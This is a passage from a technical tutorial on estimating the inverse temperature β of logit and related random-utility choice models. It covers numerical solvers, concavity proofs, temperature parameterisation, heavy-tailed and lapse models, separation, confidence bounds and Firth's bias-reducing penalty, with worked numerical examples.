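Joseph Berkson proposed another compromise in 1944. The analyst converts the observed shares into log odds and fits a weighted straight line to them, which takes no iteration. McFadden reports simulations in which this method did at least as well as maximum likelihood in small samples. But it needs many repetitions of the same decision, which most economic data lack. When analysts grouped similar decisions to make up for this, Berkson's estimates varied less from sample to sample but had more bias. The log odds are also infinite if the agent never takes one of the options.

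An observer could also choose β to match the share of best choices instead of the total payoff. In this example, setting the model's probability of the best option to the observed 60% gives β = 0.78. Regan's fit to the chess games of 1883 matched the share of top moves and understated the average loss. With losses in the same units, maximum likelihood would have matched the average loss but predicted too few top moves. If the logit rule is right, the two estimates of β converge as the record grows, so a large gap between them in a long record suggests that the rule is wrong.

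### Solving the equation numerically

The example reduces to a quadratic because the payoffs are evenly spaced and the menu never changes. For the card player, who took the $3, $2 and $0 cards 70, 26 and 4 times, the same steps give the cubic 19x³ − 31x² − 131 = 0, and solving it gives β̂ = 0.97 per dollar. With more options or less regular payoffs, there is usually no formula for the root.

Suppose the agent in the worked example also makes 40 choices between options worth 1.5 and 0, and takes the better one 30 times. These choices add 45 to the total, and the equation to solve becomes

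195 = 100 (2x² + x) / (x² + x + 1) + 60 x^1.5 / (x^1.5 + 1)

The root is at β = 0.81. At this value, the model's expected total is about 148.8 for the three-option decisions, where the agent obtained 150, and about 46.2 for the two-option decisions, where it obtained 45. The expected and obtained totals match overall but not within each kind of decision.

A computer finds such a root by first bracketing it. The score falls as β rises, as the next section proves, so the program needs one value of β where the score is positive and a larger one where it is negative. At β = 0, the model's expected total is that of random choice, so the score is positive if the agent did better than that. The program can then double a trial value of β until the score turns negative. The doubling never ends if the agent took the best option every time, because β̂ is then infinite.

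Bisection repeatedly halves the bracket. In the worked example, the score is positive at 0 and negative at 2, so the program tries 1. The score there is −7.5, which places the root between 0 and 1. At 0.5 it is +18.0, which places the root between 0.5 and 1. Eleven halvings narrow the original bracket to a width of less than 0.001.

Newton's method usually needs fewer steps because it also uses the slope of the score. That slope is minus the variance of the payoff under the model, summed over decisions. The method treats the score as a straight line and jumps to where the line crosses zero:

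new β = β + (total obtained − total expected) / (sum of variances)

Starting from β = 0, the worked example takes three steps.

| Step | β | Expected payoff per decision | Variance per decision | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0000 | 0.6667 | 0.7500 |
| 2 | 0.7500 | 1.4582 | 0.5115 | 0.8317 |
| 3 | 0.8317 | 1.4989 | 0.4832 | 0.8341 |

The third step gives an estimate correct to four decimal places, far more precision than 100 choices can support. The variance depends on β and the menus but not on the agent's choices, and McFadden says this is why programs for the logit model can be efficient. He wrote one in 1965, prompted by Phoebe Cottingham's work on the selection of highway routes.

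Newton's method can fail from a poor starting point. At β = 3 the model assigns the best option a probability of about 95%, so the variance is small and the score is nearly flat. The first step from there overshoots to about −5.3, and the next lands near 289. A safe program keeps the bracket and uses a bisection step whenever a Newton step would fall outside it.

Large exponents can also make the calculation overflow. An observer who records the card game in cents and tries β = 3 needs exp(900) for the $3 card. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) reports that the exponential overflows when its exponent exceeds about 710 in double precision (the usual format for scientific work), about 89 in single precision, and 11 in half precision.

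The remedy is to subtract the largest payoff on the menu, m, before exponentiating:

log Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ) = βm + log Σⱼ exp[β(uⱼ − m)]

If β is not negative, every exponent on the right is zero or less, so no term exceeds 1. Terms too small for the computer to represent become zero, which is harmless because the best option contributes 1 to the sum. Blanchard and colleagues analysed the rounding errors and found that the shifted formula is about as accurate as the original. They also recommend using the function log1p to compute the logarithm of 1 plus a small number. Without it, the computer rounds 1 + exp(−40) to 1, and the agent's small chance of a mistake disappears from the log-likelihood.

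With these precautions, the choice of solver hardly matters. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found the best temperature for a classifier in a fraction of a second, using ten iterations of a standard method. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) use 30 bisection steps on the logarithm of β, between −16 and 16. That lets β range from about one ten-millionth to nearly nine million, which is sensible when the unit of payoff is arbitrary.

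*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) uses ternary search on the temperature between 0.01 and 100. Each step compares the log-likelihood at two points inside the interval and discards the third of the interval beyond the point with the lower value. Ternary search doesn't need the score, but it takes about 35 steps, with up to two evaluations each, to reach the paper's tolerance of 0.0001. Bisection on the score would take 20 steps with one evaluation each. Ternary search works here because it needs only a single peak in the log-likelihood. The paper instead justifies it by claiming that the loss, which is minus the log-likelihood, is convex in log T, but the loss is convex in β and generally not in log T.

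### When to use a grid

A grid search computes the log-likelihood at a fixed list of β values and keeps the value where it is highest. In the worked example, a grid in steps of 0.1 picks β = 0.8, where the log-likelihood is only 0.03 below its maximum. The standard error is 0.14, so this is accurate enough for most purposes. But the observer has to guess the range, and a grid from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.001 takes 5,001 evaluations and is still less precise than three Newton steps. For a single β with fixed payoffs, a grid is mainly useful for plotting the curve, which shows how quickly the fit worsens on either side of the peak.

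A grid is more useful when the quantity to maximise has jumps or several peaks. Yang and colleagues also fitted a model based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people distort probabilities and weigh losses against gains. Their version predicts one gate for each game, and they scored it by the share of players who chose that gate. This score has no useful slope, because a small change in a parameter usually leaves every prediction unchanged. They therefore tried about 320,000 combinations of the model's four parameters.

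Each parameter added to a grid search multiplies the number of combinations to try, so it helps to leave β out of the grid. If the payoffs depend on an unknown discount rate, the observer can try 20 rates, computing the payoffs for each and running a short Newton's method search for β. The observer then keeps the rate with the highest log-likelihood, along with the β̂ found for it.

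## Checking that the log-likelihood is concave

Bisection and Newton's method both rely on the score falling as β rises. A falling score can cross zero only once, so the log-likelihood has at most one peak. With the logit choice rule and fixed payoffs, the score always falls unless the options within each decision are equal in value. Some other models of a noisy agent lack this property, so a program that fits them can stop at the wrong peak.

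### The second derivative

In a single decision, the score is the payoff that the agent obtained minus the payoff that the model expects. Only the expected payoff depends on β. Write it as ū = Σⱼ P(j)uⱼ. Differentiating the logit choice rule gives

dP(j)/dβ = P(j)(uⱼ − ū)

so a rise in β moves probability from options worth less than ū to options worth more. The expected payoff therefore changes at the rate

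dū/dβ = Σⱼ uⱼP(j)(uⱼ − ū) = Σⱼ P(j)(uⱼ − ū)²

The two sums are equal because the terms P(j)(uⱼ − ū) add up to zero, so replacing uⱼ with uⱼ − ū in front of them makes no difference. The sum on the right is the variance of the payoff under the model. Adding up the decisions gives

d² log L / dβ² = −Σₜ Varₜ(u)

A variance is never negative, so the log-likelihood is concave at every β. Yang and colleagues reached the same result for their airport game by writing the variance in terms of squared payoff differences between pairs of gates.

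The logit rule gives every option positive probability at any finite β, so the payoff variance in a decision is zero only if all its options have the same payoff. One decision with unequal payoffs is therefore enough to make the log-likelihood strictly concave. If payoffs are equal within every decision, the agent chooses uniformly at random whatever its β, so the log-likelihood is constant and β is not identified.

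A strictly concave function can still curve very little in places. In the example with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 and choices of 60, 30 and 10, the variances add up to 66.7 at β = 0, 48.2 at the peak and only 5.4 at β = 3. The log-likelihood is almost straight at β = 3, which is why Newton's method overshot from there.

The curvature of the log-likelihood does not depend on the agent's choices. An agent that took the same three options 10, 30 and 60 times, choosing the worst most often, would have a total payoff of 50 instead of 150. Its log-likelihood would therefore be lower by 100β. Subtracting this straight line moves the peak from 0.834 to −0.834 but leaves the curvature at each β unchanged.

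Another proof avoids derivatives. The log-likelihood of one decision is βc − log Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ), where c is the payoff of the chosen option. Take any two values β₁ and β₂, and let β₀ be the point halfway between them. Each term exp(β₀uⱼ) is the product of exp(β₁uⱼ/2) and exp(β₂uⱼ/2). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares, so

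[Σⱼ exp(β₀uⱼ)]² ≤ Σⱼ exp(β₁uⱼ) · Σⱼ exp(β₂uⱼ)

Taking logarithms and halving shows that the log of the summed exponentials at the midpoint is no higher than the average of its values at the two ends. For payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, the log of the sum is 1.10 at β = 0 and 4.14 at β = 2. The average of these is 2.62, while the value at the midpoint, β = 1, is 2.41. A smooth function with this property is convex, meaning that it curves upward or is straight. The log-likelihood is a straight line minus a convex function, so it is concave.

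A University of Washington note, *Why is the log likelihood of logistic regression concave?*, uses the same argument for a closely related model. It adds that concavity alone does not guarantee a unique maximizer; a strictly concave function has at most one.

Both proofs assume that the payoffs don't depend on β. If they do, as for a planner that allows for its own future mistakes, the log-likelihood may not be concave.

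### Models with several weights

When the observer estimates several weights at once, such as a commuter's weights on journey time and fare, the second derivatives of the log-likelihood form a matrix called the Hessian. For the logit model, each decision has a covariance matrix of its options' features, computed using the choice probabilities, and the Hessian is minus the sum of these matrices.

McFadden stated in a 1976 survey that the multinomial logit log-likelihood is strictly concave, with a Hessian that does not depend on the observed responses. The Hessian never depends on the responses, for the same reason as with a single β. Strict concavity needs a further condition, which he did not state explicitly there.

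Suppose every train costs exactly 0.2 francs per minute of travel. Raising the fare weight by 1 and lowering the time weight by 0.2 then leaves every train's payoff, and therefore the log-likelihood, unchanged. The log-likelihood has a level ridge instead of a single peak, and no amount of data from these trains can separate the two weights. A weight on the commuter's income can't be estimated from these choices either, because income is the same whichever train the commuter takes, so its weight cancels out.

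To check that the log-likelihood is strictly concave, the observer picks a baseline option in each decision and subtracts its features from those of the other options. The differences go into a table with one row for each non-baseline option and one column for each feature. The log-likelihood is strictly concave if this table has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others and no column consists entirely of zeros.

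Reverdy and Leonard state the condition through a second-moment matrix. For each decision, they arrange the options' features as the columns of a matrix X, with zeros for the last option, and they average XXᵀ over the decisions. If the average is positive definite (it gives a positive value in every direction), the weights are identified and maximising the likelihood is a convex optimisation problem. The logit log-likelihood is concave even without this condition, but the condition ensures that it has no line of different weights along which the likelihood stays the same.

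The zeros make sense only if the features are differences from the last option. With raw payoffs, a menu of three options worth $2 each would give 2² + 2² = 8 and pass the test, although it contains no information about β. Using differences correctly gives zero for this menu.

For a single β, the matrix is one number: the sum of squared differences between each option's payoff and the last option's, averaged over decisions. In the 60/30/10 example, it is 2² + 1² = 5. It is positive if any decision has unequal payoffs, so the condition agrees with the one from the variance proof.

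Reverdy and Leonard also derive a minimum number of decisions by assuming that a decision among m options adds at most m to the rank of the matrix. One column is always zero, so the limit is m − 1. An observer therefore needs at least three decisions to identify three weights from choices between pairs, while their bound would allow two. One decision can be enough to identify β alone, but it is far too little data to estimate β well.

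### Temperature and the logarithm of β

Some researchers estimate the temperature T or the logarithm of β instead of β. This only relabels the horizontal axis, so the same model still fits best, but it does change the curvature of the log-likelihood.

Let S be the score and V the sum of the variances, both at β = 1/T. The chain rule gives the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood in T as

slope = −β²S

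curvature = β³(2S − βV)

For positive β, the slope has the opposite sign to the score, so it changes sign only once. If β̂ is positive and finite, the log-likelihood rises to one peak and then falls as T increases. As T grows, β and βV approach zero, while S approaches the amount by which the agent beat random choice. For any agent that did better than chance, the curvature is therefore positive once T is large enough, so the log-likelihood is not concave in T.

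The table follows the 60/30/10 example, where the peak is at T = 1.20.

| T | β | Log-likelihood | Slope in T | Curvature in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −90.76 | +7.5 | −57.5 |
| 1.20 | 0.834 | −90.12 | 0 | −23.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −93.03 | −4.5 | +0.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −101.19 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −105.19 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The log-likelihood changes from concave to convex at about T = 1.85. Above that, it falls ever more slowly towards −109.86, its value for random choice. Any curve that falls from a peak and then levels off must become convex somewhere.

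The log-likelihood is also not concave in log β. Its second derivative with respect to log β is β(S − βV), which in this example is positive for all β below about 0.39. The second derivative with respect to log T is the same, because log T = −log β.

Where the log-likelihood has positive curvature, Newton's method moves away from the maximum. Each step goes to the point where a parabola fitted to the curve is flat, and with positive curvature that point is the parabola's minimum. From T = 2, a Newton step lands at T = 7.6 and the next at 11.8. Each later step increases T by roughly half, so the estimates never return. The same problem occurs in log β, where a step from β = 0.3 lands at β = 0.02. But a Newton step in β from β = 0.5, which is equivalent to T = 2, lands at 0.80, close to the answer of 0.83.

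The simplest remedy is to run Newton's method in β and take the reciprocal at the end. If the program has to work in T, it can drop the score term from the second derivative and use −β⁴V, which is always negative when the options differ in value. Starting from T = 2, this version moves to 0.78, then 1.11, and then converges to 1.20. Bisection works in β, T or log β because it uses only the sign of the slope.

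### Errors that keep the log-likelihood concave

The variance proof relies on the logit formula, but concavity extends to many other random utility models. Suppose the agent picks the option with the largest βuᵢ + εᵢ, where the errors εᵢ have a fixed distribution. This is the same as adding errors εᵢ/β to the payoffs. Thurstone's model with normal errors has this form. If each εᵢ has a standard deviation of 1, then β = 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors added to the payoffs.

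The log-likelihood is concave in β if the errors' joint density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave. The normal density is log-concave because its logarithm is a downward-opening parabola. The Gumbel density, which produces the logit rule, is also log-concave.

The proof uses a theorem by Prékopa, in *On logarithmic concave measures and functions*. If a function of several variables is log-concave, then integrating some of the variables over a convex set leaves a log-concave function of the rest. To apply the theorem, treat β as one more variable alongside the errors. The agent picks option i whenever

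β(uᵢ − uⱼ) + εᵢ − εⱼ ≥ 0 for every other option j

These conditions are jointly linear in β and the errors, so the set of points (β, errors) where the agent picks option i is convex. The function that equals the error density on this set and zero elsewhere is log-concave. Integrating it over the errors gives the probability of option i as a function of β, and by Prékopa's theorem the logarithm of that probability is concave in β. The log-likelihood is the sum of these logarithms over the agent's decisions, so it is also concave.

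The errors do not have to be independent. Correlated normal errors, such as those for McFadden's two bicycles, also have a log-concave joint density, so the log-likelihood stays concave in β as long as the correlations are known.

For choices between two options, a simpler theorem is enough. The probability of choosing the better option is F(βΔ), where Δ is the payoff gap and F is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the errors. *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004) gives a short calculus proof that a log-concave density has a log-concave cumulative distribution. The same holds for the upper tail, which gives the probability of choosing the worse option. The paper lists the normal, logistic, Gumbel, Laplace and uniform distributions among those with log-concave densities.

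The log-likelihood can be concave without being strictly concave. If the errors are uniform, their difference has a maximum size. Once βΔ exceeds that maximum, the agent never chooses the worse option, so the log-likelihood of a record with only correct choices stays constant as β increases further.

Changing the choice formula directly is riskier than changing the errors. McFadden considers replacing the exponential in the logit rule with another positive, increasing function F, which makes each option's probability proportional to F(βuᵢ). He sees little gain in generality and warns that losing concavity could greatly increase the computation. The convexity argument needs log F(βc) to be concave for the chosen option and log Σⱼ F(βuⱼ) to be convex for the menu. The exponential meets both requirements because its logarithm is linear.

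### Cauchy errors

The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails, so very large errors are far more common. McFadden lists the resulting model for two options, in which the probability of the better option is

½ + arctan(βΔ)/π

Bagnoli and Bergstrom report that the Cauchy cumulative distribution is neither log-concave nor log-convex. Log-concavity fails for the probability of a mistake. Raising βΔ from 5 to 10 makes a mistake about 150 times less likely under the logit rule, but only about halves its probability under the Cauchy model. The logarithm of the Cauchy mistake probability falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and it is convex once βΔ exceeds about 0.43.

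Koenker and Yoon (2006), in *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models*, see this tolerance as an advantage when the data contain a few surprising outcomes, perhaps from recording errors. Logit and normal models penalise such outcomes heavily. Suppose an agent chooses correctly 60 times when the gap is $1 and makes one mistake when the gap is $100. Under the logit rule, the mistake outweighs the 60 correct choices, and the best non-negative estimate is β = 0. The Cauchy log-likelihood falls from −42.28 at β = 0 to −42.75 at β = 0.024, then rises to −9.7 near β = 19, so a program that starts at zero and only moves uphill would stay there.

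A log-likelihood can have false peaks, local maxima that are not global, however much data the observer collects. *Asymptotic Number of Roots of Cauchy Location Likelihood Equations* (Reeds, 1985) shows this for estimating the centre of a Cauchy distribution. In large samples, the number of false peaks follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1/π, so about 27% of such samples have at least one. This result does not apply directly to β, which multiplies the payoffs instead of shifting the errors.

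An observer often cannot tell from choice data which error distribution is right. Koenker and Yoon fitted a family of models whose errors range from heavier-tailed than Cauchy to nearly normal, and they suggest using at least 500 observations to tell the models apart. With a short record, the log-likelihood is concave largely because the observer has assumed an error distribution that makes it so.

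### Lapses

An agent may sometimes press the wrong button or stop paying attention. To allow for this, the observer can assume that the agent picks at random on a fixed share of decisions and follows the logit rule on the rest. With two options and a lapse rate of 5%, the probability of a mistake is

0.025 + 0.95/[1 + exp(βΔ)]

The probability of choosing the worse option can never fall below 2.5%. When βΔ is large, the log of this probability is close to log[0.025 + 0.95 exp(−βΔ)]. This is the log of a sum of exponentials, counting the constant as an exponential with zero slope, so it is convex in β. The plain logit log-likelihood is concave because the log of summed exponentials enters it with a minus sign, but here it enters with a plus sign and works against concavity.

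For example, an agent gets 36 of 40 decisions right when the gap is $1, and 18 of 20 right when the gap is $100. The table compares the log-likelihoods of the plain logit model and the model with a 5% lapse rate.

| β (per dollar) | Plain logit | Logit with 5% lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −41.6 | −41.6 |
| 0.026 | −33.9 | −33.8 |
| 0.058 | −38.5 | −34.5 |
| 0.5 | −121.0 | −29.1 |
| 2.46 | −505.1 | −20.8 |
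| 5 | −1,020.3 | −22.8 |

The log-likelihood of the plain logit model has one peak, at β = 0.023. A β low enough to account for two $100 mistakes makes the predicted choices almost random when only $1 is at stake. The model predicts 51% correct choices in the $1 decisions, where the agent got 90% right.

When the model includes lapses, the log-likelihood has two peaks. At β = 0.026, the model attributes the expensive mistakes to ordinary noise, much as the plain model does. At β = 2.46, it attributes them to lapses and matches the agent's success in the $1 decisions. The second peak fits far better, with a log-likelihood 13 units higher, but a program that climbs from β = 0 stops at the first peak and reports a β nearly a hundred times too small.

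The observer can guard against this by evaluating the log-likelihood on a grid that covers several orders of magnitude of β, then refining the search around the highest point. An unknown lapse rate adds little difficulty. For any given β, the probability of each choice is linear in the lapse rate, so the log-likelihood is concave in the lapse rate and a simple search can find the best value.

### Mixtures of agents

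The data may come from several types of agent with different temperatures. If the observer does not know an agent's type, the likelihood of that agent's choices is a weighted average of their likelihoods under each type. This average need not be log-concave, even if the likelihood under each type is.

Suppose two agents each make 100 choices between options $1 apart. One takes the better option 90 times and the other 60 times. The observer assumes two equally common types, with unknown inverse temperatures β₁ and β₂. The log-likelihood peaks at −101.2 with β₁ = 2.20 and β₂ = 0.41. Swapping the two values only relabels the types, so there is an equal peak at β₁ = 0.41 and β₂ = 2.20. Halfway between the peaks, where both types have β = 1.30, the log-likelihood is −113.2. A concave function can't be lower there than at the two equal peaks, so this log-likelihood is not concave.

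The mixture log-likelihood has two equal peaks, and so is not concave, whenever two distinct types with equal weights fit better than any single β. This is also when the observer would want a mixture. The second peak is harmless because it describes the same population with the two types swapped, but models with more types can also have peaks that describe different populations.

The log-likelihood stays concave for some mixtures. Suppose each agent's β is a common mean plus a personal deviation, and the deviations follow a normal distribution with a known spread. The logit likelihood is log-concave in β and the normal density is log-concave, so by Prékopa's theorem the averaged likelihood is log-concave in the mean. However, a normal distribution gives some agents a negative β. A lognormal distribution avoids negative values, but Bagnoli and Bergstrom show that its density is not log-concave,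 so the same argument does not apply.

| Model | Parameter | Concave? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, fixed payoffs | β | Yes, strictly if any decision has unequal payoffs | Second derivative is minus the summed variance of payoff |
| Logit, several features | Weights | Yes, strictly if the feature differences have full column rank | Hessian is minus a sum of covariance matrices |
| Logit, fixed payoffs | T or log β | No, but unimodal if β̂ is positive and finite | Curve levels off towards random choice |
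| Normal errors, correlations known | 1/σ | Yes | Error density is log-concave |
| Cauchy errors | 1/scale | Not in general | Log-probability of a mistake levels off |
| Logit with a fixed lapse rate | β | Not in general | Probability of a mistake cannot fall below a floor |
| Two equally common logit types | β₁ and β₂ | Not if two types fit better than one | Swapping the types gives a second, equal peak |

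## Handling extreme estimates and reporting uncertainty

A concave log-likelihood has at most one peak, but it may have none. Suppose an agent chooses 20 times between two options $1 apart and takes the better one every time. The log-likelihood, −20 log[1 + exp(−β)], is strictly concave but keeps rising towards zero as β grows, so no finite β maximises it.

A finite β̂ exists exactly when the agent at least once chose an option that was not the best available and at least once chose one that was not the worst. A single choice of the middle option out of three meets both conditions. This result follows from the limits of the score. As β grows, the expected payoff from each decision under the model approaches the best on the menu, so the score approaches the agent's total payoff minus the best possible total. As β falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the agent's total minus the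 worst possible total. If payoffs differ in at least one decision, the score decreases continuously between these limits as β increases, and it crosses zero exactly when the agent's total lies strictly between the worst and best possible totals.

If the agent earned less than random choice would earn on average, the score is negative at β = 0, so β̂ is negative. Most observers rule out negative values, in which case the estimate is zero because the log-likelihood is concave. The table gives the estimates for 20 choices between options $1 apart.

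| Better option taken | β̂, unconstrained | β̂, with β ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | +∞ | +∞ |
| 15 times | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 times | 0 | 0 |
| 8 times | −0.41 | 0 |
| 0 times | −∞ | 0 |

A constrained estimate of zero can come from an agent that did worse than random choice. The agent that took options worth 2, 1 and 0 10, 30 and 60 times, respectively, earned a total of 50. Random choice would earn 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.2, so this agent's total is about six standard deviations below chance. The observer may have given the payoffs the wrong sign, or the agent may want something else. The observer should report the unconstrained estimate of −0.834 alongside the zero because it shows the problem.

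### Separation

The same problem arises in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from measured features. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, showed that all the estimates are finite only if the data overlap, meaning that no weighted sum of the features sorts the yeses from the noes without error, ignoring cases exactly on the dividing line. Otherwise, the data are called separated. For choices between two options, the feature is the payoff difference and the outcome is the option the agent took. An agent that never errs produces separated data, because the sign of the payoff difference predicts every choice.

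*The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) extends the criterion to menus of any size and to many other models. For each decision, the observer subtracts the features of each unchosen option from those of the chosen one. The estimate is finite if every change in the weights that affects the choice probabilities makes at least one of these comparisons less favourable to the chosen option. With β as the only parameter, each comparison is a single number, and the criterion reduces to the earlier rule about best and worst options, since it requires at least one positive number and one negative number.

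The proof does not need a concave log-likelihood, so the rule also holds for Cauchy errors. It can fail for bounded errors, such as uniform ones. The log-likelihood of an agent that always chooses the best option then stops rising at some finite β and stays level, so a finite estimate exists but is not unique.

When the observer estimates several weights, separation is harder to spot. Suppose a commuter pays 1 franc extra to save 10 minutes but refuses to pay 4 francs for the same saving. Any value of time between 0.1 and 0.4 francs per minute fits both choices. If the ratio of the weights stays within that range, the observer can scale up both weights without limit and the fit keeps improving. If the commuter then refuses to pay half a franc to save 10 minutes, no value of time fits all three choices, and the estimates become finite. Sablica and colleagues give a linear program that checks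 for overlap with any number of weights.

Software often fails to detect the problem. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, estimated the strength of basketball teams from 262 games, using a logit model in which the log odds of a win equal the difference in strength. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 games, so their estimate was minus infinity. R's standard routine instead returned −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. A naive test based on those figures gives no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games. *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (2020) gives an artificial data set for which a standard program for a related logit model also returns spurious estimates.

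The agent with 20 optimal choices shows how such numbers arise. Each step of Newton's method raises β by 1 + exp(−β), so the program never converges. After ten steps from zero, it reaches β = 11.2, with an apparent standard error of 61. Both figures depend only on when the program stops. For a single β, this problem can be detected by checking whether the agent's total equals the best or worst possible total.

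### One-sided bounds

If an agent chooses optimally 20 times out of 20, the data rule out small values of β but not large ones. *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession* (Geyer, 2009) proposes a one-sided interval for such cases. Its lower end is the parameter value at which the observed data have a probability of 5%.

For 20 choices at a gap of $1, the agent's probability p of taking the better option must satisfy p²⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.861. The lower bound is then

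β = log(0.861/0.139) ≈ 1.82 per dollar

If the true β were below 1.82, a perfect record would occur less than 5% of the time, so the observer can report an infinite β̂ with a 95% lower bound of 1.82 per dollar.

The bound rises slowly with more data, from 3.49 for 100 optimal choices out of 100 to 4.19 for 200 out of 200. It also depends on how hard the decisions were. Twenty optimal choices at a gap of $10 give a bound of only 0.18 per dollar, because even a noisy agent rarely makes a $10 mistake. If the menus differ, the bound is the β at which the log-likelihood equals log 0.05, or about −3.0. If several options tie for best, the observer should use the probability of choosing any of them.

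These bounds assume independent choices. If a language model is designed to give the same answer every time it is asked a question, its repeated answers count as only one choice. One optimal choice between two options is not enough to rule out β = 0, which corresponds to choosing at random.

An upper bound for an agent that scores below chance works the same way, but uses the probability of a total at or below the observed one. If the agent took the better option in 8 of 20 choices, the probability of 8 or fewer is 5% when the agent has a 60.6% chance of taking the better option each time, so the 95% upper bound is β = 0.43 per dollar.

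### Standard errors

When β̂ is finite, its standard error follows from the sum of the payoff variances, V. At the true β, the score is the agent's total payoff minus its expected total, so its mean is zero. If the choices are independent, its variance is V. One Newton step from the true β lands close to β̂ when the record is long, so

β̂ − β ≈ S(β)/V

The right-hand side has variance V/V² = 1/V, so the standard error is 1/√V. The quantity V is the Fisher information, which is the expected downward curvature of the log-likelihood. For the logit rule with fixed payoffs, it equals the observed curvature.

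In the 60/30/10 example, V is 48.2 at the peak. The standard error is 1/√48.2, or 0.144, and a 95% interval for β is 0.834 ± 1.96 × 0.144, or 0.55 to 1.12. Taking reciprocals of the endpoints gives a temperature interval of 0.90 to 1.81. This interval is lopsided around T̂ = 1.20 because equal steps in β are unequal steps in T.

The symmetric interval for β relies on the log-likelihood being close to a parabola. An alternative is to keep every β whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, where 1.92 is half the square of 1.96. In the 60/30/10 example this gives 0.56 to 1.13, almost the same as the symmetric interval. For an agent that takes the better option 9 times out of 10 at a gap of $1, β̂ is 2.20. The symmetric interval then runs from 0.13 to 4.26, and the likelihood interval from 0.53 to 5.11. The likelihood interval is more believable because the agent was only one choice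 short of a perfect record.

The same method works when there are unknowns besides β, such as a discount rate. For each β, the observer finds the best-fitting discount rate and records the log-likelihood there. The resulting curve is the profile likelihood, and the same cut-off of 1.92 gives an interval for β that allows for uncertainty about discounting. The profile is the better choice for short records and for models with extra parameters, but a perfect record still requires Geyer's bound. With 20 optimal choices out of 20, the 1.92 rule gives a lower end of 2.29, but an agent with β just under 2.29 has a perfect record nearly 15% of the time, so the error rate is far above 5%.

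Both intervals assume that choices are independent. Yang and colleagues' 80 players each chose a gate 35 times, and a player who is distracted in one game may be distracted in the next. Suppose the difference between obtained and expected payoff has a correlation of 0.1 across any two games of the same player. The variance of the score is then roughly 1 + 34 × 0.1, or 4.4, times what it would be under independence, and the correct standard error is about twice the reported one.

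When choices by the same player or within the same episode depend on each other, the observer can compute a confidence interval for β with a bootstrap that resamples whole players or episodes. The observer draws them at random with replacement until the new sample has as many as the original, then estimates β again. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. Resampling single choices would break up the dependence and make the interval too narrow.

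The bootstrap fails for a perfect record, because every new sample is also perfect and gives an infinite estimate. With one mistake in 20 independent choices, 36% of the new samples leave out the mistake and also give infinite estimates. The standard deviation of the estimates is then infinite, so the observer should use percentiles instead.

### Small-sample bias and Firth's penalty

Reverdy and Leonard tested the normal approximation by simulating an agent that chose among ten options with payoffs drawn from a normal distribution. They ran 100 simulations for each record length. For short records, the average estimate was above the true value. Beyond about 100 observations, the spread of the estimates closely matched the normal approximation.

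They attribute the bias to the tendency of an agent with positive β to pick high-payoff options, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the score already subtracts the payoff expected from such an agent. The expected payoff also flattens as β rises, so a total above the expected payoff raises β̂ more than an equal shortfall lowers it. In the 60/30/10 example, a total of 160 instead of 150 would raise β̂ by 0.226, while 140 would lower it by 0.194. Averaged over many records, the estimate is therefore too high.

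The leading term of this bias is inversely proportional to the number of choices, while the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. For 100 choices like those in the example, the bias is about 0.007, a twentieth of the standard error. For ten choices, it is about 0.075, against a standard error of 0.46. These figures exclude infinite estimates. An agent with β = 2 per dollar has about an 8% chance of picking the better option in all 20 of 20 choices with a gap of $1, and including one such record makes the average estimate infinite.

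David Firth found a penalty that addresses both problems. Firth, in *Bias reduction, the Jeffreys prior and GLIM*, adds half the logarithm of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood, which removes the leading term of the bias. For a single β, the observer maximises

log L(β) + ½ log V(β)

The information V approaches zero as β goes to infinity, so the penalty keeps the estimate finite. Kosmidis and Firth prove that this always holds in logistic regression, provided that different weights give different choice probabilities on the data. The R package mclogit offers the same penalty for choices among more than two options.

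For two options at a constant gap, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a choice to each option's count. The agent with 20 optimal choices therefore gets an estimate of log(20.5/0.5), or 3.71 per dollar. In the 60/30/10 example, the penalty only lowers β̂ from 0.834 to 0.827.

The finite estimate can make β seem better known than it is. For the perfect record, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.47 and an upper limit of 6.59, although the data provide no evidence against β = 50. No other record of 20 choices at this gap gives a higher limit, so if the true β is 7, the interval never contains it. Kosmidis and Firth point out that intervals of this kind always fail when the parameter is large enough.

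The penalty also pulls the model towards equal choice probabilities, which can make its predictions worse. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of decisions at a constant gap. After 20 choices, the penalised model predicts a mistake rate of 4.3% on average, while the raw share of mistakes averages 2%. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021) found the same trade-off in simulations, where less bias on the log-odds scale often meant more bias in the predicted probabilities, and vice versa. The penalty is therefore more useful for comparing β between agents than for predicting mistakes.

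### Priors and updating

A prior distribution describes what the observer believes about β before seeing any choices. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution. The observer can report the posterior's peak, as Reverdy and Leonard suggest, or its mean and a range that contains 95% of the probability.

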